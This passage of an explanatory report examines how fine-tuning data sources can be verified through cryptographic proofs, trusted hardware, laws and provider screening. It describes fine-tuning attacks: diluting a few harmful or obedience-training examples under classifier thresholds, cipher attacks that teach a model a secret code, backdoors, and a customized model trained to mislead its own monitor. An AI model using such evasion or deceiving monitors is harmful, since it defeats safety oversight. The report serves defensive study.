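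Many systems build commitments from a Merkle tree. The trainer hashes each example, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, the root, is left. To show that one letter belongs to a set of 5,000, the trainer needs only that letter and about 13 hashes, which are enough to recompute the root.

Let W₀ be the starting model and Wₙ the model after n training steps. The trainer has to prove that it knows a dataset D, and a batch of examples Bₜ for each step t, for which all of these are true:

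- D matches the published commitment c.
- W₀ matches the published hash of the starting model.
- Every batch Bₜ comes from D.
- Every step follows the agreed recipe U, so Wₜ₊₁ = U(Wₜ, Bₜ).
- Wₙ matches the published hash of the finished model.

Proving that nothing else was used requires checking every step from the starting model, W₀, to the model that customers use. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that if the starting model isn't fixed, a developer could train on private data first and then on the approved data. If the proof skips a step, the trainer can use other data in that step. The verifier also needs to know that the model answering customers is Wₙ. Even a complete proof doesn't cover the data that the original developer used to make W₀.

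The trainer usually can't show the verifier D or the weights, because the letters are private and the model is valuable. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* raises this objection to the protocol by Choi and colleagues, in which the trainer gives the verifier the training data, weights and code. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this disclosure by letting the verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else about the data behind it.

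### Why each training step is costly to prove

To make a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer first rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers, with arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. Each multiplication of large matrices in a training step becomes many small equations. Some functions in a language model don't reduce to adding and multiplying, so for these the trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table of correct pairs.

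The proof has to account for every intermediate value, not just the final weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of adapter training on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The proof fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software works through one layer at a time. AI chips are also poorly suited to the arithmetic, because they are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long.

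VeriLoRA, a system for proving that an adapter was trained as claimed, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, according to Xia and colleagues. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself takes. A customer who trained on 100 examples, one at a time, for three epochs would run 300 steps, and proving them would take 10 to 21 hours. That might be acceptable for a hospital that updates its model twice a year, but the method would be far too slow for the original training of a large model.

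One way to save time is to prove less. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the trainer commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then proves how well the model does on those texts, which takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. But the proof skips the training steps, so it doesn't establish which data the trainer used.

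### ZKPROV: a signed dataset without a proof of training

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, also leave out the training steps, but they try to tie the model to a particular dataset. Their system has three parties: an authority that owns the data, such as a hospital; a provider that fine-tunes and runs the model; and a user who asks it questions. It works as follows:

1. The authority arranges the dataset in a tree and signs the root together with a description of the data, such as "cancer, female, age 65+".
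2. The provider checks the signature, fine-tunes the base model and calculates the change in each layer's weights, Δ = W − W₀.
3. The provider commits to the signature, the description, the base weights and Δ. It uses the secret random numbers from its commitments to derive a "challenge vector" v for each layer, then computes a binding value b = ⟨Δ, v⟩ by multiplying matching entries of Δ and v and adding up the results.
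4. When a user asks a question, the provider picks the most relevant dataset and answers with the model for that dataset. It then hashes the question, the answer and the commitment to the dataset's description together.
5. The provider proves that the signature is valid, that it calculated Δ and b correctly, and that the hash matches. The user checks the proof.

Namazi and colleagues assume that the authority is honest, that users follow the protocol but may try to learn more than they should, and that the provider may cheat. Their security argument also relies on standard assumptions, for example that nobody can forge the authority's signature.

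They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 biomedical questions and ran the proofs on a MacBook Air. Generating a proof took 0.84 seconds for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32, and checking it took about a second or less. These figures are hard to interpret because the same times also appear as the results for one, two and three datasets with 8 layers each. A comparison with other systems also lists 122 seconds for generating a proof, with no explanation for the difference.

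The bigger problem is that the proof does not cover training. The equation Δ = W − W₀ holds for any two models of the same shape, and the provider can compute b correctly from any Δ. A provider could therefore accept the hospital's signed letters, train on entirely different data, carry out steps 3 to 5 honestly, and still produce a proof that the user would accept.

ZKPROV shows that the provider holds a valid signature for a dataset and has committed to some change in the weights. It doesn't establish that the provider used the approved data, let alone that it used nothing else. Namazi and colleagues' formal definition of a forgery covers only proofs that use a signature the authority never issued, so it doesn't support their broader claim that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. They suggest combining ZKPROV with a proof of training, which could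 link the dataset to the change in the weights.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning: a proof of every step

The system by Akgül and colleagues does prove the training. A trainer runs the job, and a verifier, such as an auditor or a customer, checks it. An optional notary records the commitments before training starts. The trainer also writes a manifest that lists the data sources, licenses, training settings and any quotas, such as a rule that medical examples may make up at most 5% of an epoch. The protocol has five stages:

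1. **Commit.** The trainer hashes each example together with its source, license and processing history, and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. It publishes the root, a hash of the starting model and a hash of the manifest.
2. **Sample.** In public mode, the trainer publishes a random seed from which the verifier can work out every batch. In private mode, the trainer proves that each batch came from the tree without revealing which examples it contains.
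3. **Prove each update.** The trainer proves that it calculated the new weights from the batch as the manifest prescribes. Each proof includes a hash of the model before the step and another after it, so the proofs form a chain.
4. **Combine.** The trainer merges the step proofs into one proof of about 4 megabytes.
5. **Verify.** The verifier checks this proof in less than 0.2 seconds.

The system reduces computation by training only LoRA adapters. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to give W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has almost 16.8 million.

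Proving a step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, with texts of 2,048 tokens, on a server with two to four large graphics processors. At that speed, proving the 300-step job would take about 1.5 to 2.5 hours. Akgül and colleagues never name the base model, and Xia and colleagues list its size as not reported, so the system may be faster than VeriLoRA, or the model may have been smaller.

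The guarantee assumes that the hashes, commitments and proof system are secure. It also allows for small numerical errors, because the proof uses rounded numbers and approximates some functions. Models trained this way were slightly worse at predicting text than ordinary fine-tuned ones. In tests, the proof correctly failed when the learning rate or another training setting was changed partway through a run.

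Verifiable Fine-Tuning excludes data outside the committed tree, because every step must use examples from the tree and an unbroken chain links the starting model to the finished one. But the trainer builds the tree and writes its labels. A dishonest contractor could add 50 poisoned letters marked "hospital records" before committing, and every later proof would still be valid. The notary's record would show only that the contractor hadn't changed the list since.

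The hospital could close this gap by signing the root of the tree, much as the authority does in ZKPROV. A verifier with the hospital's signature and the chain of step proofs would know that the adapter was trained only on the approved letters. Neither paper tests this combination.

Even then, a trainer who can choose the random seed might try thousands of seeds until one favors the letters with the worst advice. Choi and colleagues propose a way for trainers to commit to the seed in advance. Training on complete passes through the data would also help, because every letter would appear equally often.

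*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a trainer commits to a dataset and a set of model weights, then proves that the weights resulted from training on that data. Auditors can then request the result of any calculation on the data or weights. For example, a regulator might ask how many letters came from one hospital ward without reading any of them.

### Proofs of how far the weights moved

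A verifier can limit how much fine-tuning may change the model instead of tracing the data. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that the change is small overall, low in rank, or confined to a limited number of weights. For example, a customer might agree to an adapter of rank 4 or less. If the provider secretly rewrote whole layers, it couldn't produce a valid proof.

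The rank certificate relies on some algebra. A change of rank r is the sum of r simple matrices, each made from one column and one row. If the entries of the change become the coefficients of a polynomial P(X, Y), then P splits into r products:

P(X, Y) = f₁(X)g₁(Y) + … + fᵣ(X)gᵣ(Y)

The provider commits to all these polynomials, and the verifier checks the equation at one random point. If the true rank is higher than r, the two sides are different polynomials, and the probability that they agree at a random point is at most d/q. Here d is the degree of P, and q is the size of the number system, which is very large.

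Certifying an adapter's rank takes much less computation than proving the training, because the work doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But the certificate doesn't cover the data, so an adapter of the permitted rank passes whatever examples the trainer used. A limit on rank could therefore fail to prevent subliminal learning, which worked in open-weight models with small adapters of this kind.

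Shang and Chen argue that inserting a backdoor or removing safeguards typically requires larger or more complex changes than ordinary fine-tuning. But they accept that a small change can have a large effect, and they don't offer the certificate as evidence of safe behavior.

### Recording a run and replaying parts of it

In Liu and Sharma's method, the trainer keeps a signed record of every update, and a random sample of the updates is then replayed. Each record contains fingerprints of the weights and the data batch and is linked to the previous record. The software fingerprints the weights quickly by measuring them along a fixed set of directions. To change the weights without changing these measurements, a trainer would have to alter many weights at once, which a replay is more likely to catch.

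The resulting certificate can establish that a trainer used or did not use a particular example. Liu and Sharma tested it on models of up to 2 billion parameters. Its weak point is a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer and signs the records. They assume the trainer can't imitate or modify this program, but a dishonest trainer would have plenty of time to try. A slower version could replace this assumption with a cryptographic proof.

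### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed report is called an attestation. In principle, a provider could run a whole fine-tuning job this way and get an attestation that lists the training program, the dataset's hash and the finished model's hash.

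Memory and speed are the main obstacles. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), Jin, Zhang and colleagues had 16 gigabytes of protected memory, too little to train a large language model. Even a small image model took about 31 times as long to train there as on an ordinary graphics processor.

The AFTUNE system lets a customer who supplies training data check whether the provider trained on it as agreed. It trains at nearly normal speed and uses a sealed environment only for checks afterward. AFTUNE divides the job into blocks, for example four layers of the model over eight training steps. The provider saves the values at the edges of each block and sends the customer hashes of those values. Later, the customer picks some blocks, and the sealed environment recalculates them and compares the results. The customer never sees the model's weights.

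For Llama 3.1 8B, each check took about 48 seconds, and the saved values took up 146 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples. The provider can delete these values after the audit. AFTUNE can also check that a later answer came from the trained model, while the other methods here need separate tools for that.

The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on how many blocks it alters. If it alters 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10 at random, the customer has about a 65% chance of noticing. If it alters one block, the chance is 1%. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend checking the first block of layers, where the data enters, at every step to catch poisoned examples. But a provider could leave the data alone and change the weights in a later layer. To rule that out, the customer would have to check every block. For the 300-step job, that means about 300 checks, or four hours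 in a single environment.

| Method | Does it exclude undeclared data? | Reported cost | What the verifier has to trust, besides the cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKPROV | No | 1 second to 2 minutes per proof | That the provider really trained on the signed data |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Yes, beyond the trainer's own list | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Whoever compiled the list |
| Weight-change certificates | No | 8 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model | That permitted changes are harmless |
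| Training Witnesses | Yes, with a small chance of error | Training up to 19% slower | A disguised program on the trainer's computer |
| AFTUNE | Yes, if the customer checks every block | Training about 20% slower | The chip |

Researchers have defeated the attestation of current server chips by physically tampering with the machines, and Intel and AMD say their protections aren't designed to stop physical attacks. This is a serious weakness because the provider under suspicion usually owns or rents the machines. With a stolen attestation key, the provider could sign a report about training that never took place. Jin and colleagues' guarantees don't cover attacks on the chip. Running the checks at a data center that neither side controls would make tampering harder, but the provider would then have to send its secret weights there.

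## Do laws or standards require proof of source and permission?

Some do, but they mostly require documents. China's standards for generative AI call for contracts, licenses and records of where training data came from. The European Union and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data, and data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal information. None of these rules requires a provider to check a signature or a hash before it fine-tunes a model on a customer's file. Most also don't cover the typical customer, who trains on a small dataset and keeps the model private.

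### China's limits on each data source

China has the most detailed rules. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must follow the government's Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, and technical standards define safe training data. The first standard was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, issued by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. A fuller national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

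The 2025 standard counts each website domain, data supplier or open-source dataset as one source. A company must sample each source before collecting from it and again afterward. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. That term covers 29 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets.

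The company must then filter all the data, and the result must pass two tests. People check at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of these risks. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and the pass mark is 98%.

The evidence of permission depends on how the company got the data:

- **Open-source data** needs a license that the company follows, or a separate authorization.
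- **Data the company collected itself** needs collection records, and may not include anything whose owner has forbidden collection.
- **Purchased data** needs a valid contract. The supplier must also make commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, with supporting documents, and the company must review them.
- **Users' own input** needs a record that the users authorized its use. The 2025 text softened this from "must" to "should", but a company without the records still fails the standard's assessment.

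The rule on purchased data comes closest to allowing only authorized sources, because a company may not use the data if the supplier can't back up its commitments. Assessors check at least 10% of purchases. They look at documents, though, so a supplier with a convincing false history could still pass.

### A separate standard for fine-tuning data

A 5% limit makes some sense for billions of web pages, but in a fine-tuning file of 5,000 examples it would allow 250 bad ones, when ten can be enough to undo a model's safeguards.

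China has a stricter standard that covers fine-tuning data, GB/T 45652-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025). It requires that fine-tuning data contain no known safety risks after filtering. Assessors check this on a random sample of at least 10% of the data or 1,000 items. If someone hid ten harmful examples among 5,000, a random sample of 500 would miss all ten about 35% of the time.

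The same standard requires a company to check that the data fits the purpose of the fine-tuning. For data generated by an AI service, the company must record the service, its version, the date and an identifier for the data. These records would help against subliminal learning, although the standard doesn't require a record of the instructions the model was following. It only recommends checking for poisoned data, so a company can skip that check and still pass.

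One requirement could exclude well-documented data. Each type of data must come from at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1% of it. Under a literal reading, 5,000 discharge letters from a single hospital's records system would fail, even if the hospital had signed every letter.

### Who has to follow the Chinese rules

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and a standards retailer's listing, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), classifies it that way. In practice, a company can't easily ignore it, because public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people must file with the authorities before launch. Under TC260's 2024 document, the filing includes a safety assessment that covers every provision. The company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal review sign the report, but the company may do the assessment itself. In a note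 to the English translation of the 2025 standard, an editor questions how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete fiercely.

These rules apply to some customers who fine-tune another company's model. According to the consultancy AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a public service built on a fine-tuned model needs the full filing, while an application that calls an already filed model directly needs only a registration. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), confirms that a registration doesn't require a safety assessment report. A company that fine-tunes a model for a public service must therefore meet data rules that it could otherwise have left to the model's developer.

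The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. *平衡与发展*, by the lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), explains that research and internal use fall outside them. A hospital's drafting tool for its own staff would probably be exempt. A model that a criminal group trained for itself would probably be exempt too, but such a group would be unlikely to file even if the rules required it.

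### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on their developers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training and have a policy for complying with copyright law. It must also tell companies that build on the model where the data came from and how it selected the data. The summary can help a publisher find out whether a developer used its articles, but it doesn't show that the publisher gave permission.

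These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have two more years to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

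A customer who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the customer has to document only the changes and the new training data. This threshold comes from guidelines that aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Customers often don't know how much computing power a closed model took to train. The law firm Freshfields explains that they can then use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a 100-billion-parameter model on 5,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, for three epochs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the job needs about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations.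 The lower threshold is more than 3,000 times as high, and almost no customer of a hosted fine-tuning service will come near it.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, could affect more customers. They require, among other things, keeping track of where training data came from and why personal data was first collected. Someone who fine-tunes a model to build such a system would have to comply, however small the job. But White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU postponed these rules in July 2026. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

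### California's disclosure law

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public in California, regardless of how much computing they use. Substantial modification can include fine-tuning, so a small company that fine-tunes a model for a public chatbot may have to describe its data, even if the job uses far too little computing to fall under the EU's rule.

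The company has to post a summary on its website that covers the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the company bought or licensed them, whether they include personal information or copyrighted material, and the use of synthetic data. The law mostly does not apply to models for internal use, and its definition of the public specifically excludes a hospital's medical staff.

The law requires disclosure but not permission. A company could comply by truthfully stating that its dataset contains copyrighted books it has no license to use. The rights holders could then sue under copyright law, using the company's statement as evidence.

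### Permission to use personal data

Data protection law applies to fine-tuning regardless of the size of the job or whether the model is public. Kiteworks, which sells data-governance software, describes the main requirements in *AI Fine-Tuning and Customer Data*. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization needs a documented legal basis before it trains on personal data. If it collected the data for another purpose, it must also assess whether training is compatible with that purpose. California's privacy law may give people a right to opt out, particularly when their data goes to an outside AI company.

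Consent isn't the only legal basis for using personal data. An organization can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interest" if this outweighs the interests of the people the data describes, although that is harder to justify for medical records. An authorized source may therefore be entitled to supply data about people who never agreed to it. A provider that required a consent form for every person would reject some lawful datasets.

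Kiteworks writes that training on US medical records requires either patients' authorization or the removal of identifying details. This is probably too strict, because the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, lets hospitals use records for some of their own operations without asking each patient. Training a tool to draft discharge letters might qualify, but training a product for sale to other hospitals would be much harder to justify.

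People can also ask an organization to delete their data. Kiteworks calls this the hardest problem, because removing a record from a model's weights means retraining the model. Retraining is a serious obstacle for a large model trained from scratch, but for a small fine-tuning job, the hospital could delete the customized model and train a new one on the other 4,999 letters, as long as it had recorded which letters it used.

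The GDPR puts most of the burden of proof on the customer. The hospital decides why and how to use the letters, so it must be able to show that the use is lawful. The provider normally acts on the hospital's instructions. It must warn the hospital if it thinks an instruction breaks the law, but it doesn't have to investigate every file.

### Voluntary guidance

The *AI Data Security* guidance from US agencies and their partners goes further than the binding rules. It suggests using digital signatures and asking suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products are free of known compromised data. Companies are not legally required to follow this advice, though a large customer could require it in a contract.

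The FINOS catalogue of controls for the finance industry requires approval of each data source and prohibits using data from unvetted sources in production systems. Both rules apply at every level of data sensitivity. Their stated aim is to keep out poisoned data and prevent leaks of sensitive information. But the catalogue binds only organizations that adopt it, and it doesn't define what vetting involves, so a bank that approved its own old customer emails after a brief look could claim to comply.

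### The customer's warranty

In most fine-tuning jobs, the provider's main evidence of permission is a contract term in which the customer warrants, or promises, that it has the rights needed to upload the data. Usually nobody asks for the license or the name of the data's owner. The customer may not have checked these either, and Kiteworks notes that business contracts often forbid using a client's data for anything beyond the original service.

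If the warranty is false, the provider can typically close the account and seek compensation for its losses. Many contracts also include an indemnity, which obliges the customer to cover the provider's costs if the data's owner sues, though the provider can recover only as much as the customer is able to pay.

The owner never signed this contract and isn't bound by it. In the United States, a company can infringe copyright without knowing it, so a provider that trusted its customer's warranty might still be liable to the owner. A provider whose customer lied about permission might also have to delete the model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos, after accusing the company of misleading those users. Unlike such a provider, though, Everalbum had collected the photos itself.

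A provider could strengthen the warranty with little effort by adopting China's rule for purchased data. The customer would name the source and attach the license, and the provider would refuse the job without them. This would catch careless customers and give the provider a source to contact if it had doubts. It would also create work for thousands of honest businesses that train on their own records and have no license to attach.

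### Protecting owners and preventing misuse

Most of these rules protect people who have rights in the data, and few are meant to stop anyone from training a harmful model. The table covers the binding rules and China's standards, which companies follow when they file.

| Rule | Reaches a customer who fine-tunes? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| China's standards | Yes, for services to the public | Controlling content, protecting owners |
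| EU duties for general-purpose models | Only above one-third of the original computing power | Transparency and copyright; safety for the most powerful models |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Safety and fundamental rights |
| California's disclosure law | Yes, for public systems | Transparency |
| Data protection law | Yes, if the data is personal | Protecting the people in the data |

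China's standards do the most about harmful training data, but many of the 29 risks they list concern politics, discrimination and commercial rights. Examples that only teach a model to obey every request might not count as illegal or unhealthy. The 2025 standard also requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which could catch tampering that a review of the data missed.

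Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the dangers of their models' use. A developer that lets customers fine-tune such a model has good reason to include malicious fine-tuning in that assessment. The Act largely lets developers choose their own safeguards, which could include identity checks or signed data, but it requires neither. The rules on cloud computing and chips cover the customer's identity but not the training data.

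A dishonest customer can comply with copyright and privacy rules more easily than an honest hospital can, because people who write their own harmful examples usually own the copyright in them and don't need to include anyone's personal data.

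## How do providers screen training data, and what do the screens miss?

A provider has to examine the examples themselves to stop a customer who owns every harmful example in a file. It usually does this with a classifier, an AI model that scores how harmful each example looks, and rejects the job if too much of the file scores above a threshold. A good classifier catches most openly harmful text but does much worse when each example looks harmless. Providers publish little about where they set their limits.

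### Microsoft's check, and what other providers do

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check of the data customers supply to fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4. The check runs while Microsoft imports the data, before training starts. A classifier looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity level, the job fails at no charge and the customer gets a message naming the categories.

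Customers can't change the thresholds, even if Microsoft has let them adjust the content filters on their finished models. The documentation doesn't give the severity level or the number of bad examples that will make a job fail. Some of Microsoft's other limits are counts. Hassan K (2025), a customer training a model on engineering documents and pictures of equipment, posted an error message about the separate check for images. Microsoft's software skips images it can't accept, and the job fails if it skips more than 200.

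The four categories probably work better for screening public chatbots than for detecting malicious fine-tuning. Instructions for building a weapon may count as violence, but a file that teaches a model to write malicious software doesn't clearly fit any category.

OpenAI checks files against its usage policies, which cover more than Microsoft's four categories. A customer quoted its rejection message in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. According to the message, the file either contains "too many examples" that violate the policies or is an attempt to create a model whose answers would violate them. The first reason implies a limit on the number or share of bad examples, which OpenAI doesn't publish. The second suggests that OpenAI also considers the purpose of the whole file, but the message doesn't say how.

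AWS's post *Security best practices to consider while fine-tuning models in Amazon Bedrock* goes through a fine-tuning job step by step and covers encryption, permissions and network security. None of the steps is a check for harmful content, though Amazon may run checks that the post doesn't mention.

### How ten bad examples fit under a limit

Suppose a provider rejects any file in which the classifier flags more than 1% of the examples. A dishonest contractor adds ten harmful examples to the hospital's 5,000 discharge letters. Even a perfect classifier would flag only 10 of the 5,010 examples, or 0.2%, so the job would go ahead with all ten still in the file. In a file of 100 examples, the same ten would make up 10%, and the provider would reject it.

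Harmful examples can still be effective when diluted with ordinary data. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful examples mixed with 1,000 ordinary dialogue summaries. The model then complied with 98% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Harmful examples made up 9% of that file, so the result doesn't show what would happen at 0.2%.

Rejecting every file with a flagged example would block honest files too, because classifiers also flag harmless text. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples, an honest file of 5,000 examples will have about 50 flags, and the contractor's ten would hardly stand out. The real rate can be much higher. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 10.75% of an ordinary dataset published by NVIDIA, including a passage about people's fear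 of death. In a version of the dataset where 1% of the examples were malicious, the tool flagged none of the malicious ones.

The provider could avoid part of this problem by removing the flagged examples and training on the rest. If the classifier caught 90% of the contractor's ten examples, about one would remain. But the hospital would also lose some good letters, and the file would no longer match the hash the hospital had signed.

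### Which harmful examples a classifier catches

Hu and colleagues tested two classifiers by removing the examples each one flagged and then training a model on the rest. One dataset contained openly harmful questions and answers, and another only encouraged the model to be obedient, like the examples Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model complied with after training.

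| Screening before training | Openly harmful examples | Obedience examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 75% | 29% |
| Llama Guard, Meta's open classifier | 7% | 53% |

Llama Guard nearly solved the problem of open examples but left much of the problem of obedience examples. OpenAI's public tool did better on the obedience examples and poorly on the open ones. A provider that tested its classifier on only one kind of attack could therefore badly misjudge how well it works. OpenAI's customers report that its fine-tuning check is stricter than the public tool, so these results probably don't describe that check.

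Harmful text is also harder to spot when the same training example contains ordinary text. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed harmful questions and answers among ordinary mathematics problems. Two open classifiers, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, then blocked far fewer of the examples. A provider might catch more of them by splitting long examples into parts and scoring each part, although An and colleagues didn't test this.

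### Why judging examples one at a time has a limit

Pointwise screening scores each training example without considering the others, so it can miss harm that comes from a pattern across many examples. A doctor reading one discharge letter that omits a warning about alcohol would have no reason to object, because the letter may just be short. But if all 5,000 letters in the training set omit such warnings, the model learns to omit them too.

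A better classifier or a stricter threshold can't catch a malicious file if every example in it gets the same score as a harmless example, because any threshold that rejects the file also rejects honest files. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, showed that defenses that look for individually harmful training examples or requests are fundamentally limited in their ability to prevent fine-tuning attacks.

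Pointwise screening is still useful because it stops careless attackers and makes others work harder. But a provider also needs defenses that don't depend on recognizing a bad example in the uploaded file.

### Monitors that read the model's internal activity

Providers can monitor the customized model while the customer uses it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduced CIFR, a benchmark for comparing such monitors. It covers attacks in which fine-tuning teaches a model a secret code. The model still refuses a harmful request in plain English but answers the same request when it is written in code, and a person or an ordinary filter may not recognize the coded text as harmful.

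The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately on harmless datasets and on seven codes, then compared four ways of detecting harmful requests:

- **A content classifier**, OpenAI's moderation tool, read the text.
- **A separate frontier model**, one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, read the text with instructions to watch for codes.
- **The customized model itself** judged whether the request was harmful. It knows the code, but the attacker has trained it and could have taught it to give false answers.
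- **A probe** read the customized model's internal activity. The researchers took the values in the model's 32nd layer after the last token of the request, and trained a simple formula to turn them into a probability of harm.

The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven codes and across seven groups of harmless fine-tuning tasks. The models trained on harmless tasks received both ordinary and openly harmful requests.

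| Monitor | Accuracy on coded harmful requests | Accuracy on models trained for harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | 0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |
| Separate frontier model | 45.8–100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| Customized model itself | 87.4–99.9% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Probe | 96.8–100% | 99.6–100% |

The classifier failed almost completely, which shows that a content filter can do little about text it can't decode. The frontier model recognized five of the codes perfectly but was less reliable on two that hide a message in harmless-looking text. The probe did best overall. It detected 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of the harmful requests written in three of the codes, even though those codes were missing from its training data.

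The probe's training data had included other codes, though. When the researchers trained it only on plain text, it did poorly on unfamiliar codes, and adding a single family of codes to the training data improved it greatly. The probe may therefore fail against a kind of attack its designers didn't anticipate. The researchers didn't test it against attackers who know about it and try to evade it, or against the attacks that Davies and colleagues studied.

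A probe also can't serve as a check before training, because it works only when someone sends the finished model a request. A provider has to run it for as long as the model is in service. A probe with 96.8% accuracy would miss about three of every 100 coded requests an attacker sent, but it would flag the rest, so the provider could close the account long before the hundredth.

### Training that resists harmful examples

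A provider can instead change the training so that the model learns less from harmful text the screens miss. An and colleagues' method for this, Dual-Reference SFT, compares two fixed models, one with its safety training intact and one that the provider has deliberately trained to be unsafe. The two give similar probabilities to harmless text, but the unsafe model gives a much higher probability to harmful answers.

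The method makes this comparison for each token of the desired response. Let p be the probability that the safe model gives a token, and q the probability from the unsafe one. With the settings the researchers chose, the token's weight in training is roughly

w = 2p / (p + q), up to a maximum of 1.

If both models give a token a probability of 20%, w is 1 and the customized model learns from it normally. If the safe model gives a token 1% and the unsafe model gives it 50%, w is about 0.04, so the token has almost no effect on training. The provider doesn't have to find the harmful passage or reject the example that contains it.

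An and colleagues tested the method on three small open-weight models. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with after ordinary fine-tuning and after Dual-Reference SFT.

| Model | Openly harmful file | Harm hidden among mathematics problems | Harm hidden among dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87.8% → 2.1% | 42.2% → 1.3% | 77.2% → 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.1% → 1.8% | 81.2% → 33.3% | 83.3% → 40.9% |
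| Gemma 3 4B | 91.5% → 3.9% | 91.5% → 42.0% | 90.0% → 75.4% |

The method works very well on openly harmful files, which a good classifier might have caught anyway. It works much less well on hidden harm, the case it was designed for. Gemma still complied with three-quarters of harmful requests after training on the altered dialogue summaries. The method also weakened backdoors but did not remove them. In one test on Llama 2, compliance when the trigger was present fell from 85.5% to 26.3%.

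The new method modestly reduces task performance for honest customers. After training on clean dialogue summaries, the three models scored 1.2 to 3.2 points below the 51 to 52 they reached with ordinary fine-tuning. In the mathematics tests, the largest loss was about four points, and Gemma improved slightly. The method also made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests after training on the clean summaries. Llama 2 complied with 22.1% of these requests after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 2.1% under the new method. The other two models improved less.

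Customers with unusual needs may lose more than the average. A security company, for example, might want its model to give answers that a safe model would normally refuse, and this method would slow that learning. The method also misses any kind of harm that the provider hasn't trained the unsafe model on, because the two models will give the harmful text similar probabilities and it will count in full.

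### Scoring examples by their effect on the model

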